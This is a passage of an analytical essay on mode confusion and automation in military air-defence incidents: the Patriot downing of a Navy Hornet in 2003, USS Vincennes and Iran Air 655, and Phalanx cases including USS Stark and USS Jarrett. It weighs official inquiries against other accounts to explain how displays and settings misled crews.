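|---|---|
| Standby | Cannot fire |
| Ready | Can fire when somebody gives the order to engage |

The simpler table works most of the time, but it is wrong when a battery in automatic mode has a hostile track, which is the situation for which commanders had introduced standby. It is correct in semi-automatic mode, with or without a track. In automatic mode without a hostile track, it appears correct because readying the launchers produces no shot. Standby was meant to keep the launchers from firing until somebody had looked at a track, so the order to ready them was most likely to come when a track was present.

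Standby also hid the engagement mode from anyone who judged it by the system's behaviour. With its launchers in standby, a battery in automatic mode holds fire until a person acts, much as it would in semi-automatic mode. But that person only has to make a launcher available, rather than authorise a shot at a particular target as semi-automatic mode requires.

The system launches automatically when it has permission to fire by itself, a ready launcher and a track that meets its criteria. Crews normally supply the first two in advance, so the system fires when such a track appears. Under the standby practice, the track could appear while the launchers were unavailable. The command to make a launcher ready then met the last condition, which made it a command to fire.

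The safeguard also gave commanders a poor way to express a decision. Leaving the launchers in standby meant "do not fire yet", but readying them could mean either "prepare" or "go ahead", depending on the mode. The director could not ready the launchers and still withhold consent unless the batteries first left automatic mode or somebody stopped the engagement.

As with the altitude knob at Bangalore, the same input produced different results under different conditions. But the pilot's input changed the Airbus's mode, whereas the batteries had been in automatic mode all along. The director's mistake was giving an order, which makes it an error of commission. An error of omission may have followed, since nobody stopped the engagement during the missiles' short flight.

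### Several people with partial control

Control of the Patriot engagement was divided, whereas a pilot who presses the wrong button has at least chosen the mode, or can look for its name on the panel. The tactical director was at the battalion control centre, while the batteries had the launchers and their crews. Hawley's diagram of Patriot operations also shows an Air Force authority above the battalion, which decides whether units may engage.

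Each battery has its own engagement mode and launcher status, so a director with the usual six batteries would have had to track twelve settings to predict the effect of a single order. A common policy makes this easier, because all the batteries should then be in the same state. But if only some units had adopted standby, as the 2011 article suggests, people could not assume the same arrangement everywhere.

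The division of control also made the mistake harder to catch. A battery crew that knew it was in automatic mode could have understood the order as permission to engage, since it came from the right person and a hostile track was on the screen. The crew may have had no reason to ask whether the director had meant something else. Published accounts do not describe what the crews thought, but the order could have led to an unintended engagement even if everyone at the batteries knew the mode.

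In the Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley attributed Patriot's problems in managing an air battle more to the lack of a well-defined system of work than to individual pieces of equipment. Over 25 years, the chain of people and machines involved in a firing decision had grown, both inside and outside the unit. Standby is a good example of the problem, because the launcher control and the automatic mode each worked as intended but were dangerous when used together.

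### The official account

CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that Central Command acknowledged within two weeks that a Patriot had probably hit the Hornet. Central Command did not release the results of its investigation until December 2004. According to the summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the control centre, which designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front line also reported a missile and decided that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. With each report, the operators became more confident that they were all seeing the same threat. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

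Central Command did not explain why the operators had been fooled. If the cause was interference between neighbouring radars, it could have affected both batteries. The operators would then have taken the second report as independent confirmation when it may have had the same cause as the first.

Hawley's 2017 account of what the system had detected differs from Central Command's. According to Central Command's summary and Hawley's own 2011 article, the batteries mistook an aircraft for a missile. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the track was false and that he had never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the Hornet. Postol's hypothesis could reconcile the two versions. If the system attached a false target to a real aircraft, one investigator might reasonably call the result a false track and another a misidentified aircraft.

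The disagreement about the order affects how to classify the case. If the control centre ordered a launch, as the Post reported, somebody decided to fire, and the case resembles the Tornado's. If the centre ordered the launchers brought to ready and did not intend to fire, the case is one of mode confusion.

Hawley's version of the order is more likely, though not proven. He called the order "tantamount to an order to engage", and an investigator who knew that it had led to the launch might have summarised it as a launch order. It is harder to explain how a plain command to fire could have become the quoted words about readiness. Hawley was also well placed to know, because his team studied the incident for the Army in 2004 and he later discussed the findings with the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. However, he wrote 14 years after the event, gave no source for the quotation,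 and had long argued against using automatic mode. Central Command was closer to the evidence, but the Post's account of its summary does not mention the engagement mode.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* states more firmly that a person approved the shot. Its title refers to "approval to fire", and its description says the misidentification prompted an operator to fire two missiles. The entry is weak support for the official version because it is a short description attached to four news reports, one of them the Post's. It also attributes the Patriot system to the Navy, although the Army operated it.

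The Defense Science Board warned that the data on the war's friendly-fire incidents were often insufficient to establish the exact causes. The mode error explains why the missiles launched when they did, but the Board's caution applies particularly to whether the Hornet would have survived without it. If the director's order had only prepared the launchers, he might have used the extra seconds to recognise the track as false. But if the operators were as confident as Central Command said, he might have authorised the shot anyway.

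### Whether the director knew the mode

Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, or did not remember "in the heat of impending action" that readying the launchers would lead to an automatic engagement. A director who did not know needed to learn the mode from a briefing or a display, while one who knew but forgot needed a reminder when he gave the order.

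Hawley's wording could also mean that the director knew which mode the batteries were in but did not think through what it meant for his order. Sarter and Woods would have called this inert knowledge. It would not strictly be a mode error, because he would have known the correct mode.

Hawley says what the director intended but does not quote him or name a witness, so the evidence for what the director believed is incomplete. No public account says whether the battalion's screens showed each battery's mode and launcher status together, or whether anything warned that a prepared engagement was waiting for a launcher.

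In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) recorded that Major General Michael Vane, who had asked for their study of the shoot-downs, was concerned about operators' "lack of cognizance" of what their displays presented and their "absolute trust in automation". His complaint suggests that the screens may have shown useful information that operators did not use. But he was speaking of Patriot crews generally, and it is just as possible that the director's display made the mode difficult to see.

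### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. The board held that enough evidence had been available to stop it after the missile launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was after learning what happened.

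The board's position was reasonable in principle. In automatic mode, people contribute to safety mainly by stopping bad engagements, so someone who doesn't stop one has failed at their main remaining task. A Patriot crew can also abort a missile in flight. If the director ignored clear signs that the track was false, criticism would be fair even though he had not intended to fire.

The timing favours Hawley. If White's father reported the Navy's account accurately, the director had less than ten seconds from the launches that White saw. In that time he had to realise that his order had unexpectedly fired missiles, doubt a track that two batteries had apparently confirmed, and get an abort command to the right place. The figure is second-hand and may not cover the whole flight, but it suggests he had very little time to recover from the surprise. Hawley does not say what evidence the board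 thought should have alerted the director, so readers cannot tell from his account whether the director could have noticed it at the time.

According to the Armed Forces Journal article, the board also found Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training, and it accused developers and users of "fascination with and blind faith in technology". If the Army had trained its people poorly and encouraged them to trust the system, the director's failure to overrule it within seconds was partly the Army's fault. This does not clear him of all responsibility, but it weakens the case for singling him out for a reprimand.

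Hawley does not say whether the director received the reprimand. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true, since commanders may decline to follow a board's recommendation. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not want anyone punished.

### What the Army changed

Immediately after the Hornet's loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each shot. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to obtain permission, and wrote that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to engage, so the restriction's effect on missile defence remained unknown. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote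 in 2017.

The Army later replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley wrote in the Armed Forces Journal that Weapon Safe, like standby, prevents automatic engagements, but that operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track. He wrote that it avoided the "downside" of standby but did not say what that was. Judging by the Hornet case, one advantage is that consent no longer depends on launcher status. A crew should be able to keep its launchers ready while it examines a track, and an order to ready them should no longer count as permission to fire.

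Weapon Safe adds another setting that a crew has to remember. If the crew believes it is on when it is off, an automatic launch could surprise them, as the launch of 2 April apparently surprised the director. The setting's safety depends on how clearly the display shows its status and who can change it.

Explicit consent also does not guarantee a considered decision. Hawley and colleagues defined "positive human control" as firing decisions that result from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. On Hawley's account, the shot at the Hornet failed this test because the person whose order caused it had not decided to fire. Weapon Safe requires somebody to make that decision, but a crew that trusts every label can still consent to firing at a false track.

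Other changes addressed the false identifications. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes software that would classify airborne objects better and match reports of the same object more accurately. The Army also added satellite radio to the battalion control centre for voice and data links with the higher headquarters responsible for identification and engagement. These links could help a battalion check a track against information from outside its own radars.

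The U.S. Army's *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization* describes a later software upgrade that detects electronic attacks on the radar and removes the resulting false tracks from the operator's screen. Previously, Patriot had difficulty recognising such attacks and could fire at targets that were not there. The upgrade also lets operators request more information to help them identify an aircraft. The software addresses deliberate jamming, but the article does not establish that it would recognise accidental interference from a neighbouring Patriot radar.

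The Army changed its training less than its equipment. Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration course in which soldiers from an operational unit practised specific skills under expert instructors. The results were good, and units were able to buy more training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had gained enough experience, although research suggested that even journeyman-level skill takes several years of full-time work. By 2011, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, had concluded from Patriot's most recent operational test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

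## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily. This earlier case is much more fully documented than the two Patriot shoot-downs, for which public accounts do not describe what the operators' screens showed.

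US Navy Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the recordings with the crew's testimony minute by minute. Investigators could reconstruct the button presses at most of the consoles, but not those of the captain and the two officers who advised him, because nobody could extract data from the display system those three used.

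### Aegis and the combat information center

Aegis is a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. Its radar follows many aircraft at once over long distances, and its computers keep a track of each one and share it with other ships over a data link called Link 11. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of Fogarty's report. He wrote that identification was still a matter for human judgement.

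The crew made that judgement in the combat information center, the room from which they fought the ship. Four 42-inch-square screens displayed tracks as symbols on a map. For more detail, an operator selected, or "hooked," a track and read its data as text on a small console display. Captain Will Rogers did not normally use his own text display. He relied on operators who were better trained to read it, and they reported over voice circuits so busy that it was hard to find a chance to speak.

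Rogers had reorganised the team for the Gulf. He moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, and a less experienced officer took over as the ship's air-defence coordinator. Fogarty found that the change left the coordinator acting largely as a console operator. The adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio, which made it harder for him to check a track himself.

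### Seven minutes

The Airbus took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, while Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Three minutes later, one of the cruiser's two guns jammed. The ship turned at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center.

The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Military aircraft also used the airport at Bandar Abbas, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the Fourth of July. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark. Standing orders required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

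The radar detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced an IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens. A minute later Rogers's adviser told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

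The crew issued warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies but received no reply. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian frequency. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the command team, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile struck 38 seconds later, when the Airbus was eight miles from the ship at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its air corridor.

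### The query window that stayed at the airport

Both civil and military aircraft use IFF Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis's main computers matched each IFF reply to a track. From the Airbus's takeoff until the missiles hit, they held only a Mode III code for it, 6760. A separate panel at some consoles showed the crew replies from inside a "range gate", a window the operator placed over part of the area. The system did not always match these replies to a track.

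According to Fogarty's analysis, the identification supervisor selected, or "hooked", the Airbus on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the query window stayed near the airport because the operator had to move it by hand. His panel could therefore have shown a Mode II reply from a military aircraft parked there while he had the Airbus selected. A signal from the ground might not normally have reached the ship, but that morning the Gulf had a strong radio duct, a layer of air that carries signals much further than usual.

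The recordings support only part of this explanation. They show what the supervisor hooked and for how long, but they contain no Mode II reply from the Airbus. Nobody identified the aircraft that might have sent one. Fogarty gave his opinion that the supervisor had attributed the reply to the wrong aircraft, but wrote only that a military aircraft on the ground "could have" produced it. Crowe called this a possibility.

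Four other operators also remembered seeing a Mode II reply, one of them when the Airbus was 20 miles away. But several remembered its Mode III code as 6675 instead of 6760, so their memory of the codes was unreliable.

If the explanation is right, the case closely fits the definition of a mode error. The window's position determined which aircraft could answer a query. Attributing the answer to the Airbus would have been correct if the window had followed the plane, but the window was still on the airport. The pilots of the Korean airliner lost in 1983 probably made a similar error about their heading mode. The evidence is weakest on what the supervisor believed, which investigators inferred from his announcement and his use of the console.

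To check the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator queried the track again and received only Mode III, but the F-14 label remained. In later warnings on the military frequency, the crew addressed the aircraft as a fighter, and once as an "Iranian F-14".

Crowe argued that the mistake was not critical. He reasoned that an attacker could use Mode III or send no reply, and that the track would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 label. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, gave the label more weight, writing in his endorsement that the air-defence team was convinced from that moment that it faced an F-14. Crowe was right that Mode III alone could not have cleared the aircraft, but he considered the label separately from what followed. Crist's view better explains why people who had read the altitude correctly for several minutes then reported a descent.

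### A number with two meanings

Crew members referred to aircraft by track number, and the Airbus's number changed during its flight. The cruiser's system first assigned it 4474. At 06:48 the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over Link 11 as 4131. The cruiser's computers correctly matched the two tracks as one aircraft and replaced their own number with the frigate's.

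At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. After that, anyone aboard Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have received another aircraft's data.

Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because the link never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once. That rules out a fault in the link, but not a person who went on using the old number. The timeline suggests that somebody may have done so. At 06:52 one of the cruiser's operators hooked 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to the distant aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the Airbus at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380.

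The match may be a coincidence. The timeline does not show why the operator selected 4474 or whether he told anyone what he saw. The tactical information coordinator, at least, remembered that the number had changed. The evidence shows that the system made a mix-up possible, but not that a mix-up contributed to the shoot-down.

This would be a confusion of reference more than a mode error, since nobody would have been mistaken about a system setting. The two are related because in both, the same input produces a different result after a change the user did not make. A crew member who typed 4474 at 06:47 would have found the Airbus, but four minutes later the same number led to a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman.

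### Altitude without a direction

None of the large screens could show altitude in real time. The console's text display gave altitude as a number, among ten other items such as course, speed and bearing, and did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one. The table compares some altitudes that crew members recalled after the shoot-down with the ship's data.

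| Distance of the Airbus from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The same operator gave the first and last recollections of the aircraft's altitude. The first was too high and the last too low, so they implied a descent about as large as the aircraft's actual climb of more than 4,000 feet.

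Some crew members may have read the altitude correctly after the launch and later remembered it as an earlier reading. Fogarty noted that 7,800 feet, which one supervisor remembered, was the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Several crew members gave similar figures.

That cannot account for the reports that Rogers heard before he fired. He received correct altitudes until the Airbus was about 15 miles away. About 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The ship's tape recorder covered many radio circuits, but Fogarty does not list the coordinator's internal circuit among them, so the coordinator's exact words are known only from testimony.

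Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have swapped range and altitude on his display, or called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. The two figures were easy to confuse. As the range fell from 15 miles to 10, the altitude rose from 11,000 feet to almost 13,000, so a call of "eleven" or "twelve" could have meant either. The coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. But he also testified that he had reported a declining altitude, so if range and altitude were confused, his listeners were not the only ones who confused them.

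Rogers's adviser passed on the reports without looking at the text display in front of him, which would have shown the altitude increasing. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the inquiry. He knew the coordinator and had found him reliable.

The first official account also included the mistaken descent. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the inquiry's findings with Crowe's early statement that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour. The ship's message after the incident had reported the aircraft as descending, at 7,800 feet and 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour).

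The altitude reports are an example of the weak feedback that Sarter and Woods found in airliners. The Vincennes's crew needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, but the display showed them only one altitude at a time. The reports were not a mode error, because no setting was involved.

### Repeated presses at two consoles

The timeline shows many unsuccessful button presses at two consoles, which are easy to confuse. At one, the operator who controlled the missile system pressed "REQUEST RADIATION ASSIGN" 23 times to request that a guidance radar be pointed at the Airbus. He had the right button, but the computer rejected the requests because the air-defence coordinator had not completed the authorisation.

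The coordinator's console displayed the message "SELECT WEAPON", which required him to press the button for the type of missile. He pressed "ENGAGE" or "ASSIGN" instead, five times in all, and the same message returned each time. He pressed the correct button, "STANDARD MISSILE", three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The other operator's next request then went through.

The coordinator's difficulty partly resembles a mode error, because the console required one kind of input and he supplied another. However, the console displayed a message stating what input it required, and he may not have known which button to press in response. Crist described him as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training. The query window gave no comparable sign of a problem. The misread IFF reply helped cause the launch, which the wrong button presses at worst delayed.

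### The decision to fire

Whatever more automatic settings Aegis offered, the crew selected the weapon, requested the guidance radar, turned the key and gave the final firing authorisation before a missile left the ship. Rogers was wrong about the aircraft, but he knew that his action would launch missiles and intended it to, so his decision was not a mode error. In this respect the case resembles the loss of the Tornado more than that of the Hornet.

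Rogers had many reasons to fire besides the reported descent. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading towards him, had not answered the warnings and was slightly off the centre of its air corridor, though he thought airliners normally kept to the centre. Crowe said at a news conference that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Rogers was in effect waiting for proof that it was harmless, and he had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of the threat.

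Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, since a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. Crist thought the final report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, might have been pivotal. Crist has the better case. Rogers had held fire past the point where he had planned to shoot because one expected sign of a fighter was missing, so he was still responding to evidence. Fogarty also considered altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. However, nobody can show that a correct report would have stopped Rogers from firing.

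### "Functioned as designed"

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had reported the same division of blame from leaked findings. But the inquiry found no one culpable. Central Command censured one officer, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

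Because the recordings and the testimony differed so widely, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their analysis, he suggested that stress, concentration on a single task and "scenario fulfillment" might have played a major role. He used "scenario fulfillment" to mean that the tactical information coordinator, once convinced the track was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

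This explanation fits the sequence of events, but investigators inferred the distortion largely from the false reports it was meant to explain. The crew of USS Sides provides a partial comparison. Several saw the Airbus climbing, and two identified it as a regular Iranian passenger flight. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. But Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. The difference between the crews is consistent with the effects of stress and expectation, but it cannot separate them from the effects of the cruiser's displays.

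Psychologists addressed the question before a House Armed Services Committee panel in October 1988. Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan said that "errors of the sort made by Vincennes personnel can be anticipated", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), and that suitable procedures could make them rarer or less serious. The newspaper also quoted another psychologist, Pew, on research showing that people make more mistakes when they have to leave one task unfinished to turn to another. Rogers and his team were doing this as they divided their attention between the gunboats and the aircraft. If such errors are predictable, designers and trainers should plan for stress, and blaming stress does not rule out the equipment as a cause.

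The finding that Aegis worked as designed establishes that the radar and computers produced accurate data, but not that the design delivered those data in a form a crew could use in a four-minute emergency. Fogarty and Crowe acknowledged this limitation in their official recommendations. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the query window follow a hooked track. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the system, wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and recommended more "human engineering" of the displays. The shoot-down later prompted experiments with new displays.

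Better displays would not have solved every problem. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his adviser trusted what his colleagues said more than his own console, so the adviser might have ignored a clearer number there too. An indication on the large screens would have been more likely to help, because everyone in the command area could see them, including people who had no reason to repeat the coordinator's mistake.

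## Automatic ship and anti-aircraft guns, 1987 to 2007

The crew of USS Vincennes had about four minutes to judge an approaching aircraft. A gun that defends a ship against missiles at close range has only seconds to fire, so its crew must make most of their decisions before a target appears. The US Navy's Phalanx is the best-known gun of this kind. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx in standby, a setting in which it could not fire, when two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Between 1989 and 1996, Phalanx guns that were free to fire hit two friendly ships and a friendly aircraft.

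### How Phalanx finds and fires at a target

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with several barrels and its own radars. It is a ship's last defence against missiles that get past its other weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the Navy tested it aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, and production began a year later.

Phalanx uses one radar to search for approaching objects. When it detects one, the gun's computer evaluates whether the object is a threat, and a second radar follows it to aim the gun. Once the gun opens fire, the system tracks both the target and its own bullets to correct its aim. It then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and stops firing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that Phalanx can do all this without help from the ship's other systems.

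The crew can control the gun from a panel nearby or from another in the combat information center. In automatic mode, the computer selects a threat and opens fire on its own, although an operator can break off the engagement. In the mode the Navy calls manual, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires the gun. This mode is semi-automatic by the general definitions given earlier. In standby, the gun has power but cannot engage until someone changes the setting.

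Phalanx selects targets by how they move, regardless of whose they are, and it engages fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles. An industry source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that a crew could program it to search only for objects moving at a certain speed, such as that of a rocket. This would exclude slow aircraft but not every fast one, because a jet fighter can match the speed of the Exocet, the type of missile that hit Stark, which flies at about 600 miles per hour.

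### USS Stark and the gun in standby

In May 1987, Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi aircraft regularly attacked ships in the Persian Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* counts 330 such missions in the previous nine months. Iraq was practically an American ally, and its aircraft flew over US warships every day. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, which was patrolling international waters and never fired back.

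Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. His report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, states that Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack. Neither the lieutenant in charge of the watch nor the senior fire-control technician switched it to manual or automatic mode.

The gun's operator, who was responsible for watching its setting, was not at his panel. He had left for the toilet at about 20:50 with the technician's permission, but neither the lieutenant nor the other officer on watch knew he had gone. Fourteen minutes later the technician sent a sailor to fetch him, but he had not returned when the missiles hit.

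The captain, Glenn Brindel, had visited the combat information center at about 20:15 and told the tactical action officer, a lieutenant, to keep a close eye on the Iraqi aircraft. At about 20:57 Brindel left the bridge for his cabin. The lieutenant assumed that the aircraft would fly past. At 21:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning, but the lieutenant told him to wait.

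The Mirage turned towards Stark at about 21:05, but nobody in the combat information center noticed. Two minutes later, the pilot fired the first missile. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew first took for a ship. At about the same time, the lieutenant noticed the turn and realised that the aircraft would come very close. He had somebody call the captain, ordered radio warnings and sent an officer to the weapons control console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up first. A sailor went on deck to arm the launchers for chaff, a radar-reflecting material that can lure missiles away from a ship. At 21:09 the lookout reported an incoming missile, but the report did not reach the lieutenant. The first Exocet hit within that minute, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later.

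### What the crew believed about the gun

Three days after the attack, Brindel gave a different account of the gun's setting. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew were switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. They normally kept it in manual, he said, because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft.

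If Brindel thought the gun was in manual, he was wrong about its mode. But he may have used "manual" loosely for any setting in which the gun would not fire by itself. He was also a poor witness to what happened at the panel. According to the newspaper, he said he was in the command center during the raid, but Sharp found that he had stayed in his cabin until the first missile hit. His remark is better evidence of his usual policy than of the gun's setting that night.

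The difference between manual and standby matters because, according to unnamed officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, Phalanx would not have fired in manual but should have sounded alarms. The officials said investigators found the absence of alarms "troubling". They suspected a fault. Sharp's finding suggests a simpler explanation, that the gun was in a mode that would not have sounded them.

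The U.S. Naval Institute article instead puts the change to standby at about 21:08, after the first missile launch, and adds that the gun began searching for targets even in standby. The investigation deserves more weight on the setting because Sharp's team questioned the people involved and established the condition of the ship's equipment. The article itself calls the Navy's inquiry the more authoritative of the two official ones. But if Phalanx did search in standby, the missing alarms need another explanation.

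According to the released findings, the lieutenant, the weapons control officer and a senior radar operator believed the ship was in "Condition III White", while Brindel believed it was in "Condition III Yellow", a higher state of alert. The Naval Institute reports that the weapons control officer had not set up his console for Yellow because he thought the condition was White. The released findings do not record what the lieutenant or the technician thought the gun's setting was.

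Mistaking a ship's readiness condition is similar to mode confusion, although the condition is an instruction to people rather than a machine setting. It determines what the crew will have ready when something happens, so a captain who is wrong about it will expect a response that nobody has prepared. This mistake is the best evidence in the Stark case that people held conflicting beliefs about the state of the ship's defences.

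Leaving the Phalanx gun alone was an omission, but it was a mode error in Sarter and Woods's sense only if somebody left it alone because they thought it was already active. The investigation does not establish that anyone did, and it points instead to a mistaken belief about the aircraft. The lieutenant gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an attack, and nobody had told him that a missile was coming. An officer who expects an aircraft to fly past has little reason to enable a gun, even if he knows which mode it is in.

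### Whether the gun would have stopped the missiles

Evidence in the U.S. Navy report casts doubt on one official's claim, made to the Los Angeles Times within days of the attack, that Phalanx would have worked if the crew had switched it to automatic. The gun had intermittently failed one of its operating tests. The cause, found later, was a badly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. Brindel knew of the problem but had not formally reported it, partly because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in a mode called Battle Short. The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March, although they should have done a calibration firing every month. Some of them wrongly believed they could do so only in an area approved for gunnery.

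The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, which the U.S. Naval Institute article describes as close to the limit of the gun's field of fire. Stark could have turned to give the gun a clear shot, but it held its course until the missiles hit. The article concludes that Phalanx "might have countered both missiles" in automatic mode if the ship had also turned.

Sharp was more confident about the ship as a whole. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, his report held that Stark's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed". The newspaper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* describes a letter Brindel later sent to two military newspapers, in which he blamed the ship's radars and electronics. Some equipment may have performed poorly, but this does not explain why the crew left their last defence in standby. The inquiry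 recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the lieutenant, Basil Moncrief, but the Navy reprimanded them instead after they accepted responsibility.

### USS Jarrett's gun and USS Missouri's decoys

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was protecting the battleship USS Missouri as it shelled the coast of Kuwait. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms that day. Before dawn, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other. Missouri's crew had switched the ship's four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic in time, but none fired. Jarrett's gun did not fire either, because the missile was out of range.

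The afternoon alarm was false. Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships of a probable missile. Missouri launched chaff, which drifted down between the two American ships. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its bullets hit Missouri. A later Navy statement described the damage as "superficial". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, which mainly covers American vehicles hit by depleted-uranium ammunition, also counts one wartime incident involving a Phalanx.

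Nothing in this account suggests that Jarrett's crew were wrong about the mode. Automatic was a sensible choice because they had good reason to expect a missile. They probably didn't anticipate that the gun would target chaff. Chaff is meant to give an incoming missile's radar a false target, but Missouri's chaff gave one to the radar on Jarrett's gun.

The danger depended on decisions aboard two ships. Missouri's crew could launch chaff safely only if it did not lie between their ship and a gun in automatic mode. To foresee the accident, they needed to know the mode of Jarrett's gun, which they did not control. Jarrett's crew knew the mode or could check it, but may not have been warned where the chaff would fall.

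### Accidents during exercises

On 11 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso was in a gunnery exercise with the assault ship USS Iwo Jima about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx gun hit Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. In its first statement, the Navy attributed the injuries to unidentified objects from the gun, and did not give the gun's setting or explain why it had fired in that direction.

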